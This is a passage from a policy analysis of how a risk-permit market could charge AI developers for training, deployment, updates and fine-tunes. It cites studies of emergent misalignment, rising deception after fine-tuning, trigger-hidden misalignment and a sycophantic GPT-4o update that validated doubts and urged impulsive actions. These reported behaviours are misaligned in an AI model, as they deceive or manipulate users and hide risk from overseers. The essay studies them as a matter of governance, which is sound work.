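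In five of the seven cases where models became misaligned, stopping training earlier would have prevented it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. In one DeepSeek case, the last safe point was step 8 of 40. A per-operation charge would be tiny at both step 8 and step 40, so it would give a company almost no reason to stop at step 8. But stopping early doesn't always work. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none could learn 90 percent of the task without becoming misaligned.

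Domingues and colleagues measured how much models' behaviour changed after fine-tuning, which is close to what a permit regulator would need. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using questions outside the subject of the training. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation may be chance.

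Their scale would also need adjusting for permits, because it divides each increase by the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A fine-tune that raises the rate of deception from 10 to 28 percent scores 0.2, and so does one that raises it from 60 to 68 percent, even though the first adds 18 percentage points and the second adds 8. Permits cover added probability, so a regulator should use the increase in percentage points instead of this score.

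A single score can hide dangerous effects of a fine-tune. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tunes that had identical scores on the eight questions from the original study. In 68 percent of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.2. Deception increased in every model. Answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least, and no model's average shift exceeded 0.176. Those answers are more relevant to risk permits than rudeness or flattery, because they are closer to the catastrophes that permits would cover. But none of these tests estimates the probability of a catastrophe.

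### A withdrawn update and a worst-case test

A developer can also change a model's behaviour by accident. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company planned to correct the model by changing its training and system instructions.

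This update shows how quickly a change can reach a very large number of people, though nothing suggests that it came close to causing a catastrophe. If a similar mistake raised a service's rate from 4 to 14 permits a month, three days of it would add one permit's worth of risk. A regulator that checked versions only once a quarter could miss the mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) notes that the model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch less than a year earlier.

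Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested how much more dangerous deliberate fine-tuning could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in those fields. It may have been marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

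This kind of test would suit a permit market because a regulator can't collect permits from everyone who later fine-tunes a published model. Suppose open weights would require 240 permits as published, but 300 after the most dangerous fine-tune a skilled attacker could make. If thousands of people will download the model, the regulator should require close to 300. An outside evaluator should run the test.

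Most updates probably add little risk. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same questions as the misaligned models but with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. But training on harmless data can still make a model more harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that ordinary fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51 percent in one class of models. Neither study sampled the updates that companies actually release, so a regulator would have to collect that evidence itself, perhaps by testing a random selection of released updates.

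### Whether a safety fix should earn permits

If an update makes a model safer, the formula gives a negative number. The better filter in the earlier examples cut a service's rate from 12 permits a month to 4, so its value is −8. Under monthly surrender, the developer surrenders 8 fewer permits each month, and the regulator doesn't have to issue any.

The regulator needs to return permits only if the developer surrendered them in advance. If the developer surrendered permits for a whole year and installed the filter after four months, the regulator should return eight permits for each of the remaining eight months, or 64 in total. It should return none for the first four months, because the developer had already imposed that risk.

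As with captured carbon, the refund should never exceed the number of permits originally surrendered. Suppose a developer surrenders 4 permits a month for a service, but an unnoticed flaw has raised the service's true rate to 10. If the regulator rewarded the whole reduction when the developer repaired the flaw, the developer would receive 6 permits a month for removing a risk it had never surrendered permits for, much as a plant with a misjudged baseline earns undeserved carbon offsets.

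The regulator would also have to decide how to treat the months before the developer found the flaw. If the flaw lasted three months, the developer would have surrendered 18 permits too few. Demanding them afterwards would keep the accounts correct but discourage developers from looking for flaws. The regulator could instead hold back some permits from each year's cap and cancel 18 of them if the developer reports the flaw promptly. A developer that concealed the flaw would owe all 18 permits and a fine.

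It can be hard to tell whether a fix has worked. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first suggested that a small number of good examples could almost immediately reverse emergent misalignment. The researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, they could move models into misalignment and back repeatedly. A fix that depended on an incidental difference like this might not survive the next fine-tune.

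Some fixes also hide part of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use against misalignment. The methods reduced it, but some remained and appeared only when a prompt contained certain triggers, which could be harmless in themselves. If a service's rate fell from 10 permits a month to 2 on standard tests, but the true rate, including triggers, was 6, the developer would surrender 4 too few each month.

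Developers could also profit from measurement error by repeating a test and submitting the best result. Suppose an update has no effect on the monthly rate, but the measured difference has a standard error of 0.7 permits. A developer that submitted the best of five tests would, on average, appear to have cut its rate by about 0.8 permits, worth about $80,000 a month at the assumed price of $100,000 a permit. The regulator should therefore choose the evaluator and count every test. It could grant half of a measured reduction immediately and the rest after three months of monitoring.

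Ignoring reductions entirely would instead encourage developers to delay changes that reduce risk. Suppose a developer has finished a filter that would cut its rate by 3 permits a month and is still building a tool that would add 3. If the regulator required permits for increases but ignored reductions, the developer would have to surrender 3 extra permits a month by releasing the two separately, but none by releasing them together. It would then hold back the filter until the tool was ready.

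### How existing rules treat modifications

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how regulators of medicines and aircraft sort changes by likely importance to avoid assessing every one. In the EU and Britain, a drug company can make a minor change to a licensed medicine and notify the regulator, but it needs approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. Aviation regulators can require a new certificate for an extensive redesign. For a smaller but significant modification, they assess how the new part affects the whole aircraft, since a part that is safe by itself may not be safe once installed.

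AI rules are less settled. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, a phrase open to interpretation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

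For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the Commission's limit is about 1.3 × 10^26. A fine-tune that used 1 percent of the original computing would need 4 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the limit. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that a change of that size can matter. The Commission's rule is a reasonable way to spare thousands of small companies the duties of a model provider, but it would be a poor guide to whether an update had added risk.

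The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers changes that developers make to their own models. Developers that sign it must write a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and update it if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples of such changes include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model is used, some of which the one-third rule would miss. When a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

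A permit regulator could use the same trigger, but it would have to define "materially" with a number, because a developer deciding for itself would save money whenever it judged a change immaterial. To make this less subjective, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when a key condition is no longer met. A monthly rate could likewise apply only while the model had no access to email, for example, or while its filter blocked at least 99 percent of a set of test attacks.

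The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies obtain advance approval for some changes to medical devices that use AI. When a company applies to sell such a device, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

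In a permit market, a developer could submit a similar plan and surrender extra permits to leave room for updates. Suppose its service has a rate of 4 permits a month and it expects to make 24 small updates over the year. The regulator sets the rate at 5, and the developer can release any update of the listed kinds as long as agreed tests show that the service stays below 5. The extra permit each month costs $1.2 million over the year, while assessing all 24 updates separately would cost $6 million if a full assessment cost $250,000. The permits surrendered also cover the risk from the start.

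The FDA's task is easier because a device has a defined medical purpose, so a company can measure, for example, whether a new version detects more tumours than the last. A general-purpose model has no such limit on its uses. Advance approval would suit a new response style or a small extension of the reasoning budget better than a new tool whose uses nobody can list.

### Many small updates under one threshold

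A materiality threshold saves the regulator from assessing trivial changes, but small changes can add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 permits, and a developer makes 24 updates in a year that each add 0.4 permits of risk over the rest of the service's life. Each update is below the threshold, so the developer surrenders nothing for any of them. Together they add:

24 × 0.4 = 9.6 permits

If 20 services did the same, 192 millionths of risk would fall outside the cap. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 millionths would catch these updates, but developers could stay within the new threshold by splitting their work into 32 updates of 0.3 millionths each.

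A better rule would compare each new version with the last version for which the developer surrendered permits. The first update adds 0.4, so the developer surrenders nothing. After the second, the difference is 0.8, so the developer surrenders 0.8 permits and the second version becomes the new reference. If the regulator counts the added risk from the date of the first update not yet covered by permits, the developer makes 12 surrenders of 0.8 over the year, covering all 9.6. Dividing the work into smaller updates no longer helps the developer, because the uncounted amount can never exceed 0.5.

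This rule also makes measurement easier. Evaluators may be unable to detect a change of 0.4, but they are much more likely to detect a change of 4 that has built up over ten updates. One comparison between the first and tenth versions has less random error than the sum of ten separate comparisons.

Under this rule, the developer has to preserve the reference version, including its tools and safeguards, so that evaluators can run old and new versions through the same tests. Otherwise an improvement in the tests could look like an increase in risk. The developer would also have to protect the old weights against theft for longer.

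The rule fails if each model has its own threshold. A company could offer 100 specialised versions of a model, each adding 0.4 permits of risk, and leave 40 permits uncounted without exceeding any version's threshold. The regulator should therefore apply the threshold to the total risk that a company's updates have added across all its models, although this works only when one company makes all the changes.

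### Who owes permits for another company's fine-tune

Williams and colleagues call a company that modifies someone else's model a downstream developer. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. The platform Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which seem to be modified versions of others. If 18,000 companies each made one fine-tune, assessing them all at $20,000 each would cost $360 million. If each fine-tune added 0.4 permits and nobody counted them, the uncounted total would be 7,200, more than seven times the annual cap of 1,000 in the earlier examples.

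Neither the original developer nor the downstream developer has all the information needed to judge the risk. The downstream developer knows what data it used and what it plans to do with the model, but may know little about the model's original training. The original developer knows the model but can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues would therefore begin with voluntary guidance and with rules for original developers, and add duties for downstream developers only if those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

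When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the original developer should owe the permits. It can inspect the training data, test the result and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. It can also pass the cost on to the customer responsible. If one customer's fine-tune raised the service's rate by 2 permits a month, the developer could charge that customer $200,000 a month without changing anyone else's price.

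Williams and colleagues recognise that if original developers are responsible, they might prohibit useful modifications to protect themselves, or store customers' conversations for long periods to show that they had complied. A permit market wouldn't reduce the storage of conversations, but it would make developers slightly less likely to prohibit useful modifications, because they could allow a risky but valuable fine-tune if the customer was willing to pay for it.

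When a developer publishes a model's weights, the permits it surrenders should cover the fine-tunes that a worst-case test could foresee. A downstream developer should owe permits only if it goes beyond those. A regulator could adapt criteria that Williams and colleagues suggest. The rules must already cover the original model, and the downstream developer must either have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or have another reason to believe that its modification created an unacceptable risk. Signs of such a risk would include a large improvement at dangerous tasks or heavy use of computing. For computing, Williams and colleagues suggest a cut-off such as 10 percent of the threshold that brings original developers under the rules.

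With the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, that cut-off would be 10^24. The fine-tune of 4 × 10^24 operations would exceed it, although it is far below the Commission's one-third limit. Williams and colleagues treat the amount of computing as only one sign among several, because modifications that use little computing can also raise risk.

If downstream developers were exempt, a large company could set up a subsidiary to do its riskiest fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues suggest placing the duty on whichever company ultimately has economic control over the work. A permit regulator should do the same and count the subsidiary's fine-tunes towards the parent's total.

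Some downstream developers will be individuals who publish modified models under false names and own nothing a regulator could seize. The regulator will not be able to collect permits from them, wherever it places the point of obligation. Unless the original developer's permits or a reserve cover the risk they add, that risk will remain outside the cap.

### Charges that delay safety fixes

Requiring permits for every update could make models more dangerous if it delayed fixes. Suppose a flaw has raised the number of permits a developer's service needs from 4 a month to 12. The developer has a fix ready, but the regulator takes 30 days to assess it. The delay adds 8 millionths of risk, which would cost $800,000 in permits. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update after three days. If the withdrawal had first needed a 30-day assessment, the faulty version would have stayed in service for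 more than a month.

A fee for each assessment could prevent or delay small fixes. If an assessment costs $250,000 and a fix would save a developer one permit, worth $100,000, the developer will leave the flaw alone or wait until it has other changes to submit with the fix. If it submits one combined update every three months, a fix that is ready at a random time will wait about six weeks on average.

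The regulator could let developers release some updates immediately. A developer returning to a version that already has a rate should only need to give notice, since evaluators have tested that version. It should also be able to tighten a filter, remove a tool or reduce the reasoning budget at once. It would keep paying the old rate until evaluators confirmed the improvement, and the regulator would then refund the difference from the day of the change. The developer would lose nothing by acting quickly, and it couldn't lower its bill just by calling an update a safety fix.

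Evaluators would still have to test these updates afterwards, because a fix can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment in which Wichers and colleagues tested a prompting method meant to prevent a bad behaviour. In two of the six models, the method made the model more willing to produce that behaviour when explicitly asked. If a fix turned out to have raised the rate, the developer would owe the extra permits from the day it released the fix, but would not be fined if it had reported the change honestly.

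## Combining the points, and one developer's bill under each design

Requiring permits at only one point, whether training, deployment or updates, covers only part of a model's risk. A regulator could instead split the obligation, so that a developer surrenders some permits before training and more for each month it holds or uses the model. Alternatively, the regulator could make each company surrender permits every year for everything it trains and runs, without tying them to particular models.

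To compare the designs, suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations. Training and testing carry 10 millionths of risk. Staff then use the model internally for three months, at a risk of 5 millionths a month. The developer then sells access for nine months, at 4 millionths a month. These monthly rates include the risk of theft.

The developer makes 24 updates while the service runs. After three months, a better misuse filter removes 1 millionth a month for the remaining six. After five months, a new tool adds 2 a month for the remaining four. The other 22 updates change nothing. The total risk is:

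10 + (3 × 5) + (9 × 4) + (4 × 2) − (6 × 1) = 63 millionths

### Splitting the obligation

Under a split obligation, the developer surrenders 10 permits before the training run, then 5 a month during internal use. Once the service opens, it surrenders 4 a month for three months, 3 a month for two, and 5 a month for the last four.

This schedule requires each number roughly when someone can first estimate it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, calls this the determination time and warns that an obligation is hard to impose before the quantity it depends on is known.

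Mansur's warning against charging twice along a supply chain applies here too. If the regulator set the training charge to cover the model's whole life, the developer would surrender 63 permits before training and another 53 month by month, or 116 in total. To prevent this, the regulator must charge for each risk only once. Training permits could cover whatever happens during training runs and contained tests, and monthly permits could cover theft and everything the model does elsewhere.

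The regulator would need to avoid charging twice for the same risk. Suppose theft of the weights accounts for 1 of the 4 millionths of risk a month while the service runs. If the regulator also charged 1 permit a month for holding the weights, it would collect nine permits too many over nine months. If the developer trained the model further after release, it would owe permits for the risk of that training before starting it. The monthly rate would cover any extra risk from the finished version.

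### A refundable deposit before training

A regulator could instead collect a large deposit of permits before training and return the ones the developer turned out not to need. Bottle deposits work the same way. A shopper who pays a 10-cent deposit on each of 100 bottles and returns 90 ends up paying $1, or 10 cents for each missing bottle, without anyone having to detect littering. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011) lists similar schemes for car batteries, motor oil and tyres.

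The method can work for any kind of pollution, as Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, prove. In one version of their model, a firm produces its output from clean inputs (c), such as labour and equipment, and emissions (d). One more unit of clean input adds *a* units of output, and one more unit of emissions adds *b*. If each unit of emissions does damage *m*, the government could tax emissions at that rate. It could also leave emissions untaxed and use two other rates:

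tax per unit of output = m ÷ b

subsidy per unit of clean input = m × a ÷ b

The model assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, which implies that output equals ac + bd. The firm's tax minus its subsidy is therefore:

(m ÷ b) × (ac + bd) − (m × a ÷ b) × c = m × d

The firm pays exactly what a direct tax on emissions would have cost, although the government has measured only its output and clean inputs.

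If an industry produces several pollutants, Fullerton and Wolverton would base the deposit on the worst one and refund part of it for the others. For AI, the worst case might be publishing the weights, which required 240 permits in an earlier example. The developer would deposit those 240 permits plus 10 for training, and get back 187 of the 250 if it imposed only 63 millionths of risk.

The developer would have to prove that it had been careful to get its permits back. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) favoured environmental deposits and bonds partly because these could shift the burden of proof in this way and make polluters pay for uncertainty. *A flexible assurance bonding system* proposes setting the bond at the best current estimate of the largest damage that might follow. No company could post a bond that large for a global catastrophe, so an AI deposit would have to reflect the highest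 credible probability of catastrophe instead.

But a deposit of 250 permits would cost $25 million at the assumed price of $100,000 each, and a year's interest at 8 percent would add $2 million. Four such developers would tie up a cap of 1,000 permits while together imposing only 252 millionths of risk. The regulator also couldn't safely return the permits that cover publication while the developer still had weights it could publish.

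A smaller deposit could rise and fall with the remaining risk. *Bonds, bankruptcy & waste cleanup* (Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley, 2020) models a mining bond that the government recalculates each period, so that it would always cover the cleanup if the mine closed immediately. An AI developer could keep three months of permits on deposit, which would be 15 permits during internal use and 12 when the service opened. If the developer couldn't buy more, its customers would have three months to find another service.

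Deciding what earns a refund is harder. Fullerton and Wolverton admit that officials may struggle to identify every clean input and that a generous refund could tempt people to steal waste and hand it in. They argue in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* that a tax and subsidy may still be easier to enforce than a direct tax on pollution. That depends on whether safe conduct is easier to prove than dangerous conduct. A developer can easily prove that it closed a public service after four months. But proving that a filter works takes the same tests as setting a monthly rate, so for safeguards a deposit offers little advantage over the split obligation.

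### One yearly obligation for each company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate large frontier AI companies, with less emphasis on particular models or uses. They don't propose permits, but much of their argument would support a yearly permit bill for each company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities or tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or a change to an old one. One of their reasons is that nobody can say clearly what counts as a new model when developers keep modifying and combining old ones. Under this approach, the regulator in the invented case wouldn't have to decide whether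 24 updates had produced one model or 25.

Training is becoming just as hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computing twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and what counts as training if a model keeps learning while customers use it. With a single bill, the model or stage an activity belonged to would matter less, but the regulator would still have to estimate each activity's risk.

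Some risks also don't belong to any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Models can be more dangerous together, too. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Suppose the agent carries a risk of 3 millionths a month and the weaker model 1, but the two working together carry 6. Separate bills would add up to 4 permits, while a single bill for the whole company could come to 6.

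Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Once a medicine has left the factory, its maker normally can't make it riskier. A hosted model is like the bank's product in this respect, while published weights are closer to the medicine, although other people can still modify them.

Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A permit regulator could require each of these companies to surrender permits at the start of the year for its planned activities, then adjust the number as plans changed. If training and the twelve months of use counted as one accounting period, the company in the invented case would owe 61 permits at the start, assuming it hadn't planned the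 two important updates, and a net 2 more once they took effect.

The company shouldn't wait until the end of the year to surrender its permits. Boyd observes in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* that American polluters don't always meet their obligations, even when the law defines those obligations well.

A company might try to escape the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers.

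Their rule works less well for dangerous models from smaller developers. If ten companies each spent $900 million and imposed 63 millionths of risk, 630 millionths would fall outside the cap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* opposes general thresholds based on a company's size for this reason, citing the influential models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It adds that such thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending largely avoids that problem. But Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to the risks from systems behind the frontier.

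A regulator could add a trigger based on performance. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. A small company whose model met that definition would have to surrender permits regardless of its budget. This would bring back some of the disputes over individual models that the company-wide rule was supposed to avoid.

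Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger determines which companies are covered, but a permit market also needs a rule for how much each company owes. They warn that if a law applied only to companies whose models had shown dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Deciding whom to cover by a spending threshold avoids that problem. The problem returns when the number of permits a company owes depends on test results, which is another reason to start untested models at a high rate.

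### Six bills for the same model

The table applies each design to the invented case. The training charge is an assumed 40 permits per 10^27 operations. The last column is based on the assumption that, under the designs that charge for changes, evaluators assess every update.

| Design | Calculation | Permits owed | Risk assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training charge | 2 × 40 | 80 | 0 |
| One assessment at release | 9 × 4 | 36 | 1 |
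| Release plus updates | 36 + 8 | 44 | 25 |
| Release plus updates, with credit for reductions | 36 + 8 − 6 | 38 | 25 |
| Split obligation | 10 + 15 + 38 | 63 | 27 |
| Yearly company bill | 10 + 15 + 38 | 63 | 27 |

The developer could also have taken two other precautions. Better containment could have cut the risk of training from 10 millionths to 6. Tighter limits on what staff could connect to the model could have cut internal risk from 5 a month to 3. The next table shows how many permits the developer would save with each of these precautions, and with the filter it installed three months after release.

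| Design | Better containment | Tighter internal access | Filter after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One assessment at release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release plus updates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release plus updates, with credit for reductions | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Split obligation | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Yearly company bill | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The training charge collects 17 permits too many. Lowering the factor to 31.5 would make the bill exactly 63, but the developer could still reduce its bill only by using less computing, whatever it did with the model afterwards. Similarly, American nuclear operators paid the government for protection against the cost of accidents, and their fees depended on each plant's maximum power output. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that these fees can't have encouraged any precaution except choosing a smaller plant.

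A single assessment at release leaves out the 25 millionths of risk from before release and the net 2 millionths from updates. Under a cap of 1,000 permits, 27 such developers could operate with 972 permits while imposing 1,701 millionths of risk. Only safeguards that are ready by the assessment reduce the number of permits a developer owes. If the filter had been ready by then, the developer would have owed 27 permits instead of 36.

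Requiring permits for updates as well counts the new tool, so the developer could surrender 8 fewer permits by not adding it. But the total still omits the 25 permits for risk before release. Crediting the filter lowers the total from 44 to 38, which is further from the true figure, because leaving out the credit had partly offset that omission. The credit is still an improvement because it gives the developer a reason to install the filter.

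The assessments could become expensive. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), major releases come roughly every 110 days. If ten companies each kept that pace and every model had 24 updates, charging for releases and updates would require about 830 assessments a year. At the earlier assumed price of $250,000 each, they would cost about $207 million. A materiality threshold could reduce the number. If routine tests screened out the 22 updates that changed nothing, one model would need 5 assessments under the split obligation instead of 27.

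The split obligation and the company bill both come to 63 because the example gives both the correct risk for every stage. A real regulator would have only estimates, so agreement between the two totals would not be evidence that either was right. If the regulator put the total risk of internal use at 5 millionths instead of 15, both bills would fall to 53, and permits would not cover the other 10 millionths.

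Trout proposes a way to get better risk estimates for a related scheme, in which large developers would pay the government a fee for each training run in return for disaster cover. A yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would determine the fees. Respondents would estimate the risk and predict how others would answer, and they would earn more for answers that were more common than predicted. For example, if they predicted that 10 percent would call internal use very risky and 30 percent did, those who gave that answer would earn more. In theory, respondents without a conflict of interest do best by answering honestly, as long as most others do the same.

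Developers profit from low risk estimates, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee. Its competitors would have a reason not to understate its risk, because a low estimate would reduce their rival's fee. Trout would fine collusion heavily and acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if the experts answer honestly, the survey can't correct a mistake they all share.

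### What would change the ranking

Under Mansur's rule, a regulator should choose the point with the lowest total of four costs: failing to take cheap precautions because companies have no reason to, monitoring, leakage, and losses from undeserved credits. If good estimates were free, the split obligation and the company bill would work better than the other designs in the invented case, because they reward all three precautions.

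Expensive assessments could reverse that. Suppose each of the three precautions costs $150,000. Together they prevent 16 millionths of risk, worth $1.6 million at the permit price, for a net benefit of $1.15 million. With routine tests to screen updates, the split obligation needs four more assessments than a single charge at release. These cost $1 million at $250,000 each, so the split obligation is better by $150,000, but it would be worse by $50,000 if each assessment cost $300,000. If the regulator then chose a release charge, it would have to issue fewer permits to make up for the risk that charge leaves out, and it could only guess how many fewer.

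The ranking also depends on how much risk comes before release. If training carried 0.5 millionths and internal use 0.1 a month, a charge for release and updates, with credit for reductions, would leave only 0.8 of 38.8 millionths uncharged, and the regulator could reasonably skip two assessments. If precautions made no difference, a training charge with the right factor would be best, because it would need only an audit of the computing.

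Different designs are open to different kinds of leakage. Under a charge at release, each month of internal use in place of public service would save the developer in the invented case 4 permits and add 1 millionth of risk. Under a company bill with a spending threshold, customers could instead move to exempt developers. Suppose customers who account for 1 of the 4 millionths of risk a month switch to a smaller company with weaker safeguards, where the same use carries 2 millionths. Over nine months, the large company would owe 9 fewer permits, but total risk would rise by 9 millionths, and 18 millionths would be outside the cap.

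Credits help only if the improvements are real. If the filter did nothing, the true total would be 69 millionths, and the split obligation and the company bill would each be 6 permits short. A regulator that couldn't test filters reliably might do better to refuse credits.

The choice between the split obligation and the company bill depends on the source of the risk that a model-by-model account would miss. If that risk comes mostly from models working together, or from stolen methods and sabotage inside a few large companies, the company bill would cover more of it. The split obligation would cover more if the risk comes from capable models built by companies below the spending threshold, because it applies to a model regardless of who trained it.
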